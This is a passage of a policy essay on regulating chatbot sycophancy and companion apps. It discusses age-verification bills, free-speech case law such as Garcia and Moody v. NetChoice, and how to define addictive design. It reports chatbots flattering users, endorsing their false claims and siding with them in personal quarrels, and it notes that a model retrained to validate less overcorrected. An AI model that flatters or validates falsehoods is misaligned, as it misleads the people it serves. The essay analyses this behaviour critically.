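Adults are entitled to enjoy things that are not good for them, and some users of companion apps know exactly what they are paying for. Forbidding a fictional lover from saying "I'll miss you" would interfere with a private pleasure, with little evidence that it harms most of the people who choose it. This is a good argument against banning affectionate characters for adults, but a weaker defence of the April update, which changed the behaviour of a general assistant without asking anyone. It also overlooks the effects on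 other people, as when a chatbot convinces someone that they were right in a quarrel with their partner.

Rules for children avoid some of this difficulty but create other problems. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, Mullin (2026) objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* to another bill in Congress that would make one set of choices for all parents. Age checks also affect adults. Under the GUARD Act, people could have to provide identification, biometric data or financial data each time they talked to a companion chatbot, according to the news site The Record. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. An audit that protects every user could be done without collecting anyone's age.

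Companies can also argue that the US Constitution protects what their chatbots write. In *Garcia*, the judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as speech at that early stage, but she allowed the company to raise its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court considered the question, so the ruling is a weak guide to what other courts will do.

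A company will find it hard to argue both that its chatbot flatters because users preferred it and that the flattery is protected speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about which posts to show can be its own expression, but it left open the case of feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". Saying that the chatbot merely learned what users like makes the flattery look less like the company's own speech. The company could instead call the chatbot's manner a deliberate editorial choice, but that would strengthen the case that company design is the cause.

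A law that told chatbots to disagree with users' political opinions would be very hard to defend in court. A rule about the size of an exit button, or a requirement to test whether a model endorses false medical claims, would be easier to defend because it would interfere much less with anyone's opinions. Disclosure rules can also be blocked. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled contentious categories such as hate speech. Regulators would do better to ask for error rates on checkable facts than for a company's views on which moral opinions deserve validation.

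Even researchers find sycophancy hard to define, and their graders and experts struggled with its subtler forms. "Addictive design" is also hard to define. The term had not appeared in the operative provisions of EU legislation before these proposals, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026). ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, calls the category "made-up" and says that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could include books and television.

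Heavy use does not prove addiction, as ITIF says, but a law against manipulation does not need a medical diagnosis. Courts already apply broad words such as "unfair" and "reasonable" to particular facts. A regulator could also start with a narrow definition, such as endorsing a user's false claim when the claim can be checked, and exclude praise for short stories. This definition would miss some harmful flattery, including most bad advice about relationships, but companies would know what they had to measure.

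The remaining worry is that regulation would make chatbots cold. People in the experiments liked a firmer chatbot less. A company afraid of lawsuits might also stop its chatbot from comforting anyone, and someone in distress could lose a source of support. Companies can reduce this risk because warmth and agreement are partly separable, so a chatbot can kindly tell users they are mistaken.

A poorly designed target could still make chatbots overcorrect, as one small model did when researchers trained it to validate people less. If regulators scored only undeserved agreement, companies could pass by making their chatbots contradict everyone. An audit should also count how often the model disagrees with users who are right.
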